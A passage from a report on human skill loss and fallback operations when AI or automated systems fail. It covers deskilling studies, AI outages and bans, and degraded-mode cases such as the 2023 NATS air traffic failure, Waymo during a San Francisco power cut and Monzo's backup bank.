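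Evidence on never-skilling is even thinner. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared the later independent work of doctors trained with AI and doctors trained without it. Those trained with AI did better, but the study included only six doctors.

No comparable finding exists for radiologists and pathologists, who also use AI to detect disease in images. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study.

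### An accounting firm that removed its software

None of these doctors went years without doing an unaided colonoscopy. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes people who did stop doing a task by hand, at an accounting firm in northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. For seven years, the firm had used software to manage its clients' fixed assets, which are long-lasting possessions, such as machinery, whose recorded value falls each year. The researchers call such software cognitive automation, a term that covers programs that follow fixed rules as well as learned models, so the case is evidence about handing over office work in general.

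The work is harder than it sounds because an asset can lose value at one rate in a company's accounts and at another in its tax return. If nobody reconciles the two, the difference can build up for years until it is difficult to trace. The law and the tax agency give little practical guidance, so accountants learn mainly by doing the work.

The software still worked when the firm removed it to simplify and standardize its IT systems. The replacement automated less, and the firm discovered only after the switch that its accountants had forgotten how to do the job by hand. Three experienced accountants said they were struggling, and one felt unsure how to do the task at all. iTnews' *AI and skillsets* reports that this caused major problems for clients.

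Aalto University's *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating* describes the staff as unable to perform core accounting tasks. This is too broad, because the staff had difficulty with one specialised process. Some of them may also never have learned it at the firm, since three of the accountants who did this work had been there for one to five years, while the software had been there for seven.

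#### How reliance and falling awareness fed each other

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe the process as a loop. The software worked well, so the accountants relied on it, and both they and their managers became complacent. They paid less attention to what the software was doing, to checking its results and to keeping up their own knowledge. Their skills eroded, which made them more dependent on the software. One accountant said that with automation "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things".

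The researchers compare this to drinking coffee to cope with tiredness. Coffee works quickly, so the drinker puts off sleeping better, stays tired and needs more coffee. Similarly, the accountants could rely on the software or take the slower route of understanding the work. As long as the software produced acceptable results, no one had to notice the loss.

Bainbridge's account fits this case better than Gan and Gan's model does, because a firm that had foreseen the decay would presumably have retrained its accountants before removing the software.

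The accountants laboriously relearned the task by doing it. The interviews cannot show how much of their earlier competence returned. Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports that the accounting manager still considered the software highly beneficial and thought complacency had left his team unprepared.

#### How far the interviews can be trusted

The researchers held 25 interviews with 16 people between 2016 and 2020, 13 of them at the firm. They had set out to study accountants' views of automation in general and came across the skill loss by accident, so they are less likely to have led interviewees towards it. In follow-up interviews, they avoided the term "skill erosion" until the interviewee raised it.

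But people's memories of what they used to know are weaker evidence than a test. The replacement system also gave the accountants more work, and someone who misses a convenient tool may describe that extra work as a loss of skill. The researchers then focused on this firm because the problem had occurred there. One such case shows that skilled office staff can lose the ability to take over, but not how often they do.

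### What a decisive field study would need

The Polish study measures performance but does not establish a cause. The accounting study gives a convincing explanation, though it has no measurements to support it. The two studies may also describe different problems. The accountants had not done the task by hand for up to seven years, so skill decay is a likely explanation. The doctors kept practising throughout, so attention is a more likely explanation for them than skill decay.

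The experiment that Gan and Gan propose, with random assignment, practice records and regular unaided tests, could be adapted to distinguish lost skill from reduced attention. The tests should start before people first use the AI. Doctors could search recordings of colonoscopies in which experts had already identified every growth, so a change in patients could not affect the score. Recordings do not test how well a doctor handles the camera, so researchers would also need results from real examinations, including withdrawal time. They should test people on the first day after the AI is removed and again a few weeks later. If performance recovered within days without retraining, the problem was probably attention.

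Practice records would show whether the people who practised least declined most, as expected if skills decay without practice. In Poland, comparison with a few centres without the tool would have shown whether detection fell everywhere when the screening programme stopped.

Such a study would have to be large if it relied on real patients. Suppose AI lowered unaided detection from 28.4% to 22.4% and the comparison group stayed at 28.4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 1,700 unaided colonoscopies from each group in each period, or 6,800 in total. They would need more if results varied much between doctors.

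Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for one period with AI and one without, in random order. If AI weakens a skill for months, doctors who use it first will carry the harm into their period without it, which will distort the comparison. Trials with separate groups avoid this problem but need more doctors.

Hospitals could collect some of the data during normal work. Norway's national endoscopy registry already records the reason for each colonoscopy, the withdrawal time and whether the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. If it also recorded whether AI was on, each hospital could track how well its doctors perform without it over several years.

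## What happened when AI services failed or were withdrawn

The colonoscopy studies could not rule out that patients or workloads had changed at the same time as the tool. An outage avoids much of this problem because everyone who uses the model loses it at once, for reasons unrelated to how skilled or busy they are. Researchers call such an event a natural experiment because it divides people into groups almost as random assignment would. People choose when to start using a model, however, and *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) points out that this choice may depend on their skill, motivation or current project.

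Researchers usually compare people who lost access with similar people who did not:

effect of losing access = change in the affected group − change in the comparison group

Suppose programmers who lose a model complete 8% less work than the week before, while programmers elsewhere complete 5% less because a holiday is approaching. The estimated effect of losing the model is the difference, a fall of 3 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if both groups' output would otherwise have changed in the same way.

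Outages are an imperfect test of whether people can take over from a model. Most last a few hours, so people can switch to another model or do something else until the service returns. A fall in output during an outage doesn't prove that anyone has lost a skill. A programmer who completes ten changes a day with a model and six without it may have completed six a day before she started using one.

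### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the ban about four weeks later. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared GitHub users in Italy with users in Austria, France and Spain. It covered more than 36,000 users over the four working days before the ban began and the four after, stopping before Easter.

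They found no clear overall change in output. On a typical day, about 23% of users did something that counted as productive, such as submitting code. The 95% confidence interval for the ban's effect on that share runs from a fall of about 4% to a rise of about 9%. However, Italian users became about a third less likely to close an issue (a report of a bug or other problem).

Less experienced users seemed to do better without ChatGPT. They were about 2 percentage points more likely to produce something on a given day, though this was borderline significant, and projects accepted more of their proposed changes. Novices may have been wasting time on ChatGPT's wrong answers. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which 52% of its answers to programming questions were incorrect and readers overlooked the errors 39% of the time. Another possibility is that ChatGPT distracted novices. The researchers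 measured experience by the age of a GitHub account, so an experienced programmer who joined GitHub late would count as a novice.

Bonabi and colleagues studied the same ban and reached a different result. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the four-week ban, during it, and for four weeks afterwards. Losing ChatGPT reduced developers' output by 6.4%, and they used fewer programming languages that were new to them. Access increased output most for less experienced developers, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found.

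The different time windows may explain part of the conflict. Someone who loses a model on Saturday can spend the next week finishing work already under way, so the loss may not affect their output until they start the next project. The studies also used different comparison countries and measures of output. Neither measured a complete loss of AI, because GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, still worked in Italy, and Google searches for ways around the block jumped.

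Both results are now mainly of historical interest. In 2023 programmers typically asked ChatGPT a question and copied the answer. A current coding agent can write and test a whole change, so losing one leaves programmers with far more work to do themselves.

### Traders who waited for the model to return

More recent evidence comes from automated trading. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of AI outages from January 2025 to October 2026. It contains 303 disruptions to Anthropic's services for software developers and 175 to OpenAI's, each lasting between one and 24 hours. They averaged 2.8 hours at Anthropic and 5.1 at OpenAI. Providers gave no root cause in 95% of status reports. Where Wu found a stated cause, the most common were problems at an underlying cloud service (27%), changes to software or settings (20%) and too much demand (19%).

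Wu matched these outages with activity on Ethereum, a blockchain that publicly records new trading programs and their trades. The programs profit from opportunities such as price differences between exchanges. The table shows how many accounts released a new program around an eight-hour outage at Anthropic or OpenAI, relative to the normal number.

| Day | Accounts releasing a program (normal = 1) | 95% confidence interval |
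|---|---|---|
| Day of the outage | 0.67 | 0.49 to 0.92 |
| One day later | 0.82 | 0.57 to 1.17 |
| Two days later | 0.66 | 0.51 to 0.86 |
| Three days later | 1.23 | 0.90 to 1.69 |

If 100 accounts normally released a program each day, about 338 would do so over these four days instead of 400. Some developers apparently released their programs late, although the rise on the last day could be chance. Wu suggests that the second dip comes from programs that were still at an early stage when the outage began. The ledger doesn't show whether a developer switched models, wrote code by hand or took the day off. It also doesn't record who uses AI, so the evidence for the link is the timing and the lack of a significant fall in the same operators' other programs.

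Trading programs already in use kept running during outages. Trades that exploited price differences continued at 99% of their normal rate. These programs must act within milliseconds, so they cannot wait for a hosted language model to answer. Forced sales of borrowers' collateral were less frequent during outages, and Wu could not establish why.

A company that checked only whether its service was running could miss this kind of dependence. Its software might keep working through a model outage even though its engineers could not change it. That matters most if the software develops a fault during the outage.

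### Four working days without language models

Public records show what people produced but not how they coped. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that asked frequent users in South Korea to give up language models for four consecutive working days. Ten people completed it: six students, a DJ, a content creator, a junior developer and a private English teacher. They wrote in a diary when they felt the urge to use a model and gave an interview afterwards.

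Participants often avoided the work or did it less well. One postponed tasks until the study ended and stopped trying to write perfect English in emails to her professor. Another gave up organising information she would usually have given to a model. Others carried on but misjudged how long the work would take, and one had to change her schedule or work overtime. Choosing search terms had once been routine but now felt like too much effort.

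Some users asked other people for help. They worried about being a burden, but two found a person more helpful than a model. An organisation could reduce this worry by naming colleagues for staff to approach during an outage. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 119 software practitioners. Their responses suggested that some people turn to models before documentation or colleagues, so they may be out of practice at using those sources when an outage occurs.

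Working unaided also had benefits. Participants understood their work better because they had to follow the reasoning themselves, and felt more strongly that the result was their own.

Two participants' accounts suggest never-skilling and possibly skill decay. One student had never completed a coding task without ChatGPT and said she would not have joined the study if she had had a coding assignment due. The junior developer called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug" and blamed his habit of copying code to and from a model without understanding it. Oh and colleagues think the disruption shows that people had reorganised their work around instant help, not that they had become less skilled. The study did not test what participants could do before they used models, so it cannot rule out either explanation.

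The researchers collected 200 diary entries, but this count is weak evidence of how often participants missed the model, because they had to write at least five entries a day. Ten people writing five entries on each of four days would produce exactly 200. Participants had also volunteered, knew when the study would end and could quit at any time. In a real outage, they could not have moved a difficult task to the following week.

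Some workers may cope better than these participants did. Wu cites research by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues on customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months. When the assistant went down, the agents kept working at their faster pace, apparently because they had learned better routines from it. An outage can therefore show learning as well as lost ability. Support agents may learn useful phrases by reading a model's suggestions, but someone who hands over an entire coding task sees less of how it is done.

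### Three providers in trouble on one morning

The overlapping disruptions at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, began on the morning of 3 September 2026. The times below are in Pacific Time and come from ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*.

| Provider | First sign of trouble | Reported fix | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6:23 am | 9:16 am | None reported |
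| OpenAI | About 7:43 am | 9:15 am | A "routing error" |
| xAI | Between 6:23 and 7:45 am | 10:05 am | An outage at SpaceX's data centre in Memphis |

Some people first suspected that a shared cloud or network supplier had failed. But Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud reported no downtime, and Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic, said its services were working normally.

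SpaceX, xAI's owner, then said that the Memphis failure had affected Grok and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic may have been one of them, because it had agreed in May to rent all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis. But the apology did not name the partners, and Anthropic also uses other companies' infrastructure, so the connection is unconfirmed.

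OpenAI's problems began about 80 minutes after Anthropic's. Some users on X suggested that people who had lost access to Claude and Grok had moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but also with an unrelated routing error, and no provider has confirmed an overload.

Both theories matter to a firm that uses one provider as another's backup. By Wu's figures, Anthropic and OpenAI were each disrupted for about 5% of the period, assuming that a company's own disruptions did not overlap. If the two companies failed independently, both would be disrupted at once about 0.3% of the time, or roughly 25 hours a year. Many disruptions affect only some products, so a given customer would notice fewer hours. But the estimate would be too low if both companies rented computers in the same data centre.

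Overflow would be a problem even if the companies shared no equipment. Suppose two equally large providers each run at 70% of their capacity. If one fails and all its customers move to the other, demand rises to 140% of the second provider's capacity. A firm that tests its backup on an ordinary day won't detect this problem, because other customers aren't switching at the same time. The firm needs to ask both providers where their models run and whether it can reserve capacity in advance. It also needs staff who can do the most urgent work if neither provider is available.

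### The Microsoft outage of November 2026

A much longer failure affected Microsoft's Outlook, Teams, OneDrive and the web versions of Office on a Friday in November 2026. According to Hindustan Times, Microsoft said healthy servers had begun to fail automated checks. The system moved their work to other servers, which became overloaded and failed in turn. Engineers restarted servers and restored earlier settings, but Microsoft reported only partial improvement after 14 hours.

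Several technology executives told Hindustan Times that companies may be accumulating "comprehension debt", in which AI agents change software faster than engineers can understand it. This could make the people who repair an AI-dependent system less capable, as well as those who use it. But Microsoft has not attributed the outage to AI-written code, and a slow repair is not evidence that its engineers had lost the necessary knowledge.

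Microsoft also announced on its status account that it had fully resolved the problem, but users kept having trouble for hours. An office that dismissed its fallback team because of that announcement would have had to call it back. Staff should check that their own work goes through before dismissing the team.

The outage also cut people off from Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. ITPro's *Looking for workarounds* reports that the company CultureAI found one in 11 Copilot users switched to another AI tool. Of those who switched, 40% used free accounts or tools that needed no account, and a third of that group entered personal or sensitive business data. That works out to about 12 in every 1,000 Copilot users. Harmonic Security found a 120% rise in Copilot users visiting free AI tools.

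Both companies sell products that help employers control how staff use AI, so they benefit from making the problem look large. Harmonic's percentage is hard to interpret without the number of people who normally used free tools. Even if CultureAI's count is right, 10 in 11 users did not switch, and nobody has reported whether they worked by hand or waited. Working by hand would have been unusually hard that day, because many of them had also lost the email, files and chat they would have used.

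Security specialists quoted by ITPro advise employers to approve a backup tool before an outage and tell staff about it, so nobody has to choose one under pressure. Harmonic's Michael Marriott suggests allowing free tools for public material but blocking confidential documents from them. Staff would then have to postpone confidential work or do it themselves, so employers need to decide which of those tasks cannot wait.

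### Suspensions that lasted longer than an outage

When a model is unavailable for weeks, people cannot simply wait for it to return. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a US export control directive ended all customers' access to it. They regained access on 1 July. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) tracked 297 programmers who had used the model during its first three days and compared them with 8,908 who had used Claude Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

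Most of the programmers switched to another model. Hua examined their pull requests, or proposals to add code to a project. Among pull requests marked as made with Claude, the share that named Fable 5 fell from 82% to under 1%, and about 75% now named Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 had scored almost 11 points lower than Fable 5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding test.

The switch made little measurable difference. When Fable 5 was available, projects merged (accepted) 1.4 percentage points more of the programmers' pull requests within a week (confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). The programmers did not appear to slow down during the suspension, when they opened an average of 5.0 pull requests a day, compared with 4.8 before the model's release. After access returned, only 27% of their Claude-marked pull requests listed Fable 5.

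However, acceptance is a weak measure of quality here. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the programmers themselves had merged 95%, usually without anyone else's approval. Before Fable 5 existed, they already merged about 93% within a week, so a better model could hardly raise the rate. The quality of the code could therefore have fallen, or the effort behind it risen, without affecting Hua's results.

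The programmers had also used Fable 5 for only three days, too little time to reorganise their work around it or lose skills. They could return to a model that many of them already knew, from the same provider and in the same software. A firm that had to move its prompts and tests to a different provider would probably find switching harder.

Employers can also withdraw access to a model. According to Hindustan Times, Microsoft cancelled its internal Claude Code licences in June 2026 because of the cost and encouraged its engineers to use its own GitHub Copilot instead. The engineers could therefore replace one coding agent with another, as the Fable 5 users had done.

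These cases show that losing one model can be manageable when a substitute is ready. We learn almost nothing from them about whether the same programmers could work for 19 days without any model. To find out, an employer would have to withhold every model for long enough that staff could not just postpone the difficult work, then check the quality of what they produced.

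## Case reports of fallback run at reduced capacity

Programmers who lose a model can often wait for it to return, but air traffic controllers, railways and banks can postpone only some of their work, and they rarely have enough people to work as fast as the machine. They can prepare a degraded mode by deciding beforehand which work continues, which waits and which stops.

The best accounts of operating at reduced capacity during a failure come from official reviews and the companies involved. They describe single failures in detail but cannot show how often a planned degraded mode works. Companies also have an interest in making their own response look good.

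### Designing a reduced service

Suppose an insurer uses a learned model to assess 2,000 claims a day, and its staff could assess 200 without the model. The insurer's plan for a day without the model might have six steps.

1. Rank the work. A family whose house has flooded needs money for a hotel today, while a claim for a broken phone can wait a week. The insurer might stop selling any policy that needs the model to set a price.
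2. Measure how fast staff work by hand. They should handle an ordinary mix of claims with the tools they would have in an outage, and the time should include phone calls and corrections.
3. Cap demand. If the insurer keeps accepting 2,000 claims a day, the urgent ones may get lost among the rest. It could ask customers with minor claims to apply later.
4. Change the thresholds. The insurer might pay claims under £200 without assessing them and require two signatures above £10,000. Looser limits let some fraud through, much as reviewers in Gan and Gan's model trade missed errors against false alarms.
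5. Define the trigger. The plan should name who can start the degraded mode and how long staff may wait for a repair before they do.
6. Define the return to normal. Staff need to enter their decisions in the main records and check the model's first results before it takes the full load again.

For a bank, the impact tolerance would set the minimum service that these steps have to deliver.

### The UK air traffic failure of August 2023

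NATS, the main provider of air traffic control in the UK, uses software to convert airlines' flight plans into a form its controllers can use. At 8:32 on 28 August 2023, a public holiday, the software received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The route involved Devil's Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in France, which both have the code DVL. The software mistook Devil's Lake for the point where the flight would leave UK airspace, which made the route impossible. It then shut down, as designed, so that controllers would not receive false data. The backup ran the same software on the same plan and shut down too, all within about 20 seconds.

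*Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which the UK's Civil Aviation Authority commissioned from an independent panel, reports that the software handled 700 to 800 flight plans in a typical busy hour, while staff could enter about 60 by hand. The control centre at Swanwick had only seven terminals for manual entry, because staff normally used them just to correct the few plans that the software rejected. The centre at Prestwick also had terminals, but nobody there had trained to enter a full plan.

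The NATS control system stores flight plans for the next four hours, so controllers did not lose their information at once. But stored plans go out of date as aircraft change their route, speed or height, and staff had to enter those changes by hand. NATS therefore limited traffic in stages, starting about an hour and a half before the stored plans ran out at 12:32.

| Limit took effect | Flights allowed per hour | Information available to controllers |
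|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | 360 | Stored plans, going out of date |
| 12:30 | 60 | Stored plans almost used up |
| 13:00 | 30 | Plans and changes that staff had entered by hand |

The first limit was six times the number of plans that staff could enter by hand in an hour. It could be that high only because the stored plans still covered most flights. NATS estimates in its final investigation report that this limit allowed about 75% of expected traffic. The last limit was only half the number of plans that staff could enter by hand. By then staff were busy with aircraft already in the air, including flights due to enter UK airspace within 30 to 40 minutes for which NATS had no up-to-date plan.

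The limits held aircraft on the ground at airports in and around Europe. They could not stop aircraft already in the air, and they did not apply to departures from farther away, such as the United States. Staff could also make exceptions, and during the UK-wide limits they let another 365 flights operate after checking that controllers could handle them.

#### Safe flights and stranded passengers

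NATS found no air traffic safety incidents during the failure, and the CAA's panel judged the manual arrangement satisfactory for safety. One day without an incident is not enough evidence that the risk was unchanged, but controllers kept traffic within the limits of the information they had.

NATS counted 5,592 flights in UK airspace that day in its preliminary report, about a quarter fewer than the 7,536 it had forecast. Some of the missing flights took routes around the UK, and airlines cancelled others. The limits delayed another 575 flights by nearly two hours on average. The CAA estimates that the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers, including about 300,000 whose flights were cancelled.

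NATS had lifted all the limits by 18:03, but the disruption lasted much longer. Airlines had cancelled flights because nobody could tell them when the limits would end, so some of the restored capacity went unused. At 20:30, Gatwick expected only four arrivals an hour, compared with about 20 normally. Aircraft and crews were in the wrong places, and some crews had used up their permitted working hours. Bristol Airport was still dealing with the effects a week later.

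Better warnings could have reduced this waste. European network managers announced the first limit only 15 minutes before it took effect, and several airports and airlines learned of the failure from the news. NATS feared that early warnings about faults it might soon fix would cause needless disruption. Airlines and airports told the panel they would still prefer early warnings, and the panel recommended earlier notice and frequent updates.

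#### Delays in finding the fault

NATS began manual entry at once, but its engineers had few set deadlines for seeking more help. An engineer who could fully restart the system was on call at home and took an hour and a half to arrive. Nobody contacted the software's supplier for more than four hours, and the supplier estimates that it then found a solution within 30 minutes. NATS' investigation also found that no single person was in charge of the whole incident. A rule for when to switch to the degraded mode therefore needs to come with a rule for when to seek help with the repair, such as calling the supplier after one hour.

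Tests in June 2024 showed that the original 2018 version of the software would have limited the failure to a single flight by sending that flight's plan to staff and continuing to process the others. A 2021 rewrite had removed the check this required, without NATS' knowledge. After each major update, an organisation should test whether one difficult case still goes to a person or stops the whole system, because this affects how many staff it needs.

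The CAA had paid more attention to whether the fallback was safe than to how much traffic it could handle. Its panel recommended that the CAA give lost capacity more weight when choosing which air traffic systems to audit.

### A queue calculation

The figures from 28 August show why NATS had to limit traffic. If demand had continued as normal, the backlog would have grown by

(plans arriving per hour − plans entered by hand per hour) × hours

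Suppose 800 plans arrived each hour and staff entered 60 by hand. Automatic processing stopped at 8:32 and resumed at 14:27, 5.92 hours later. The backlog would be (800 − 60) × 5.92, or about 4,380 plans. Clearing it by hand would take 73 hours if no new plans arrived, and it would keep growing if 800 still arrived every hour.

Once automation returns, the time to clear the backlog is

backlog / (restored processing rate − arrival rate)

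NATS reports that the restored software processed the next four hours of plans in about nine minutes. If those four hours contained 3,200 plans, the software processed about 21,300 an hour and would have cleared the backlog in about 13 minutes.

The real backlog was probably smaller, because airlines cancelled flights and staff no longer needed plans for flights that had finished. The calculation also counts plans rather than flights, and the 800 probably includes many revised plans, because NATS had forecast an average of only about 314 flights an hour over the whole day.

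The software could clear its backlog in minutes, but airlines needed days to move the passengers. Other organisations could make the same mistake of estimating recovery time from the software's speed alone. An insurer's model might assess two days of delayed claims in an hour, but if a surveyor must then visit each damaged house, customers will still be waiting weeks later.

The formula also helps to set a cap on arrivals. If arrivals equal the manual rate, the backlog stops growing, but staff have no time to reduce it or correct earlier work. A cap at half the manual rate, like the last limit that NATS imposed, leaves them half their time for that work.

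### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

A fire at an electrical substation on 20 December 2025 cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. But a car may sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm that its choice is safe.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that Saturday. But requests for confirmation rose so sharply that a backlog formed, and the slow responses added to congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

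Local officials gave a harsher account at a hearing the following March. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

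Waymo's count of 7,000 crossings and the county's count of 1,500 stalled cars measure different things, so they can both be right. At the hearing, Waymo blamed its slow responses on a surge in requests for remote help. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

#### Staffing for unrelated problems

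Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many remote workers it has per car, but an invented example can show how such a team becomes overwhelmed. Suppose a company runs 1,000 cars, each with a 1% chance of needing help at any given moment. If the cars' problems are unrelated, an average of 10 will need help at once, with a standard deviation of about 3. A team of 20 workers, each helping one car, would be large enough more than 99% of the time.

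A power cut gives many cars the same problem at once. If the chance that a car needs help rises to 10%, about 100 cars will need it at the same time, and 80 will have to wait. The company would not have seen this risk in its records from ordinary days, because the team almost always had workers to spare.

The same event can also make each request harder to handle. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut knocked out mobile networks, which remote staff need to reach the cars. Waymo told the hearing that the surge also delayed its answers to calls from emergency crews. Some robotaxis blocked others, so staff may have had to move one car before freeing the next. An analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that this is difficult if remote staff treat each car as independent.

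Waymo eventually paused its service and directed cars to pull over and park so it could return them to its depots in waves. It has since begun giving cars more information about power cuts so they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also told the hearing that it had created a system for ranking urgent problems. Fewer confirmation checks should shorten the queue, but nobody will catch the mistake if a car misjudges a junction it crosses without one.

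A company could also decide in advance to stop accepting new trips when cars have waited more than, say, two minutes for help. This would keep more cars from getting stuck, though it would not free those already waiting. An office that relies on a hosted model needs a similar rule, because an outage sends every case to its staff at once, as with the hypothetical bank's fraud alerts.

### Failed signals on a railway

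Railways have long had rules for running trains when signals fail. Network Rail, which manages most of Britain's railway, restricts access to parts of it when signals are not working properly. NATS compares its own traffic limits with these restrictions.

British rules let a signaller authorise a driver to pass a failed signal in some circumstances. The driver must then go slowly enough to stop short of anything on the track. If the failure affects a longer stretch, the railway may allow only one train into it at a time. If each train takes ten minutes to get through, at most six can pass in an hour, and the time signallers and drivers spend talking will reduce that further.

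The railway keeps some trains moving, at lower speed and frequency, but accepts a greater risk of human error. Signalling equipment normally prevents two trains from entering the same section, whereas this procedure relies on two people understanding each other, so they repeat instructions back to each other. Their skill can also fade, because a driver may seldom need to pass a failed signal.

### A bank with a simplified copy of itself

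Monzo, a British app-based bank, has a backup called Monzo Stand-in. The backup is software rather than a group of people, but it also keeps only the most important services running. Monzo says customers can still pay by card, withdraw cash, make and receive transfers, check their balance and freeze a lost card.

*How Monzo tolerates full cloud outages* (Lawson and Chatfield, 2025) describes a backup with 18 software services, compared with more than 3,000 in the main system. The backup declines all payments to gambling companies and does not support some niche products. It costs about 1% as much to run as the main system.

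The two engineers cite the NATS failure as a reason to write different software for a backup. Monzo's main system runs on Amazon's cloud and the backup on Google's, and each has its own code for approving payments. A bug or cloud failure that stops one is therefore less likely to stop the other. But the two programs may reach different decisions about the same payment. Monzo tests for this by sending a share of real payments to both and investigating any increase in disagreements.

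The main risk Monzo accepts comes from the delay in copying data between the systems. Suppose a customer has £150 and spends £100 just before the main system fails. If the backup has not yet received the record of that payment, it will still show £150 and may approve another £100 payment, leaving the customer £50 overdrawn. Monzo considers this extremely unlikely because copying is normally almost instant. It could avoid the risk by waiting for both systems to record every payment, but then a fault in either one would stop payments.

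People still decide when to use the backup. Engineers can turn it on for particular services or groups of customers, and Lawson and Chatfield write that incident leaders have the authority to do so. Afterwards, engineers gradually return customers to the main system. The main system accepts the backup's payment decisions without reconsidering them, so the bank does not reverse a payment it has already approved in a shop.

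In August 2024 a fault disrupted most of Monzo's systems for about an hour, and the bank used the whole backup for all its customers for the first time. Monzo reports that the most important services kept working. It had good reason to expect this, because a small number of customers use the backup at all times as a test. But the evidence comes from the bank itself, and a one-hour failure does not show how well the backup would serve customers if features were missing for a week.

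| Service | What continues | What the service drops | Risk it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATS without automatic flight plans | Aircraft in the air and a limited number of departures | Most departures from nearby airports | Outdated or mistyped data, and long delays |
| Waymo after it paused service | Moving cars out of traffic and back to depots | Passenger trips | Stalled cars blocking roads until staff can help |
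| Railway with failed signals | Some trains at low speed | Normal speed and frequency | A misunderstanding between signaller and driver |
| Monzo Stand-in | Cards, cash, transfers and balances | Gambling payments and some niche products | Payments larger than the customer's balance |

### When to stop and wait for repair

A slow fallback can do more harm than waiting for the main system to be repaired. People may make mistakes in work they rarely do, and somebody has to reconcile their results with the main records. Both the fallback work and the reconciliation can take staff away from the repair.

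NATS told the CAA's panel that about 200 more staff could manually provide 80% of the software's capacity during the busiest seven months of the year, but it expected them to make enough additional errors to create an unacceptable safety risk. The review includes no measured error rate, and NATS also had a financial reason to oppose the larger team, which it estimated would cost £10.75 million a year. The panel agreed that neither safety nor cost justified such a large team, but it asked NATS to look for smaller improvements that would keep more flights moving.

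This argument applies to attempts to match the machine's capacity, so it does not count against a small manual service. The 60 flight plans an hour that staff could enter on 28 August were essential because controllers needed current information about aircraft already flying.

When work can wait, a short outage may not justify a manual service. Suppose an insurer's model normally assesses 100 claims an hour and its staff can assess 10. During a two-hour outage, staff would finish 20 of the 200 claims that arrive. If the restored model can assess all 200 within minutes, manual work helps only those 20 customers, who get an answer up to about two hours sooner. That is worthwhile if the 20 include urgent claims, such as one from a family whose house has flooded. If staff take claims in order of arrival, they might do better to wait, or to spend the time checking what the model did before it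 failed.

Stopping is the better fallback when the work stays safe while paused, a delay does little harm, and a mistake would be hard to undo. A bank can hold a large, suspicious transfer for an afternoon more easily than it can recover the money from a criminal. But it should not stop all card payments, because some customers could not buy food or get home.

A system also needs a safe place to stop. An aircraft can wait at the gate but cannot stop over the Atlantic, so NATS restricted departures and used its manual capacity for aircraft in the air. A driverless car can stop safely in a parking space, but in the road it may block a fire engine. The rules for stopping a Level 3 car when its driver does not respond deal with one car at a time, which other traffic can usually get past. Axios warns that hundreds of stopped robotaxis could block roads in an earthquake, flood or fire.

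Stopping office work partway can also cause harm. If an insurer's model fails after cancelling a customer's old policy but before issuing the new one, the customer has no cover. A plan for stopping work should therefore tell staff which half-finished cases to complete or reverse before leaving the rest until the model works again.

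## What drills, audits and surveys show about lapses

A plan for running a service at reduced capacity relies on guesses about how many people will be available, how fast they will work and what information they will have, and drills can test those guesses. Audits and surveys can show whether staff still practise between drills. Several cover airline pilots, and the US aviation regulator has encouraged manual flying since 2013.

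### Three kinds of drill

In a tabletop discussion, the people who would respond to a failure talk through what they would do. In a simulation, they do the work on invented or past cases while the real service runs as usual. In a live drill, the organisation switches off the normal system and staff do real work without it.

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a ward could manage without its electronic records. In a tabletop discussion, a nurse might ask where staff would look up each patient's drug doses, and the group might realise that the only copy is in the records system. The meeting takes an hour and puts no patient at risk. But everyone may wrongly assume that the nurses can still fill in a paper drug chart.

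A simulation would test that assumption. Nurses would write orders for invented patients, and a pharmacist would time them and count the mistakes. A live drill might also reveal that the label printer needs the records system, or that half the night shift joined after the hospital stopped using paper. But a mistake during a live drill could harm a real patient, so the hospital would need to be able to restore the system at once.

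| Type of drill | Staffing | Skill | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop discussion | Roles that nobody fills | Only what people believe they can do | Missing documents and access rights, if somebody asks about them |
| Simulation | Time per case, and so the number of people needed | Speed and errors on cases with known answers | Whether staff can work from the records the trainers provide |
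| Live drill | Who is on shift and what other work they must drop | Performance on real cases, though the correct answer may be unknown | Hidden links between the failed system and other tools |

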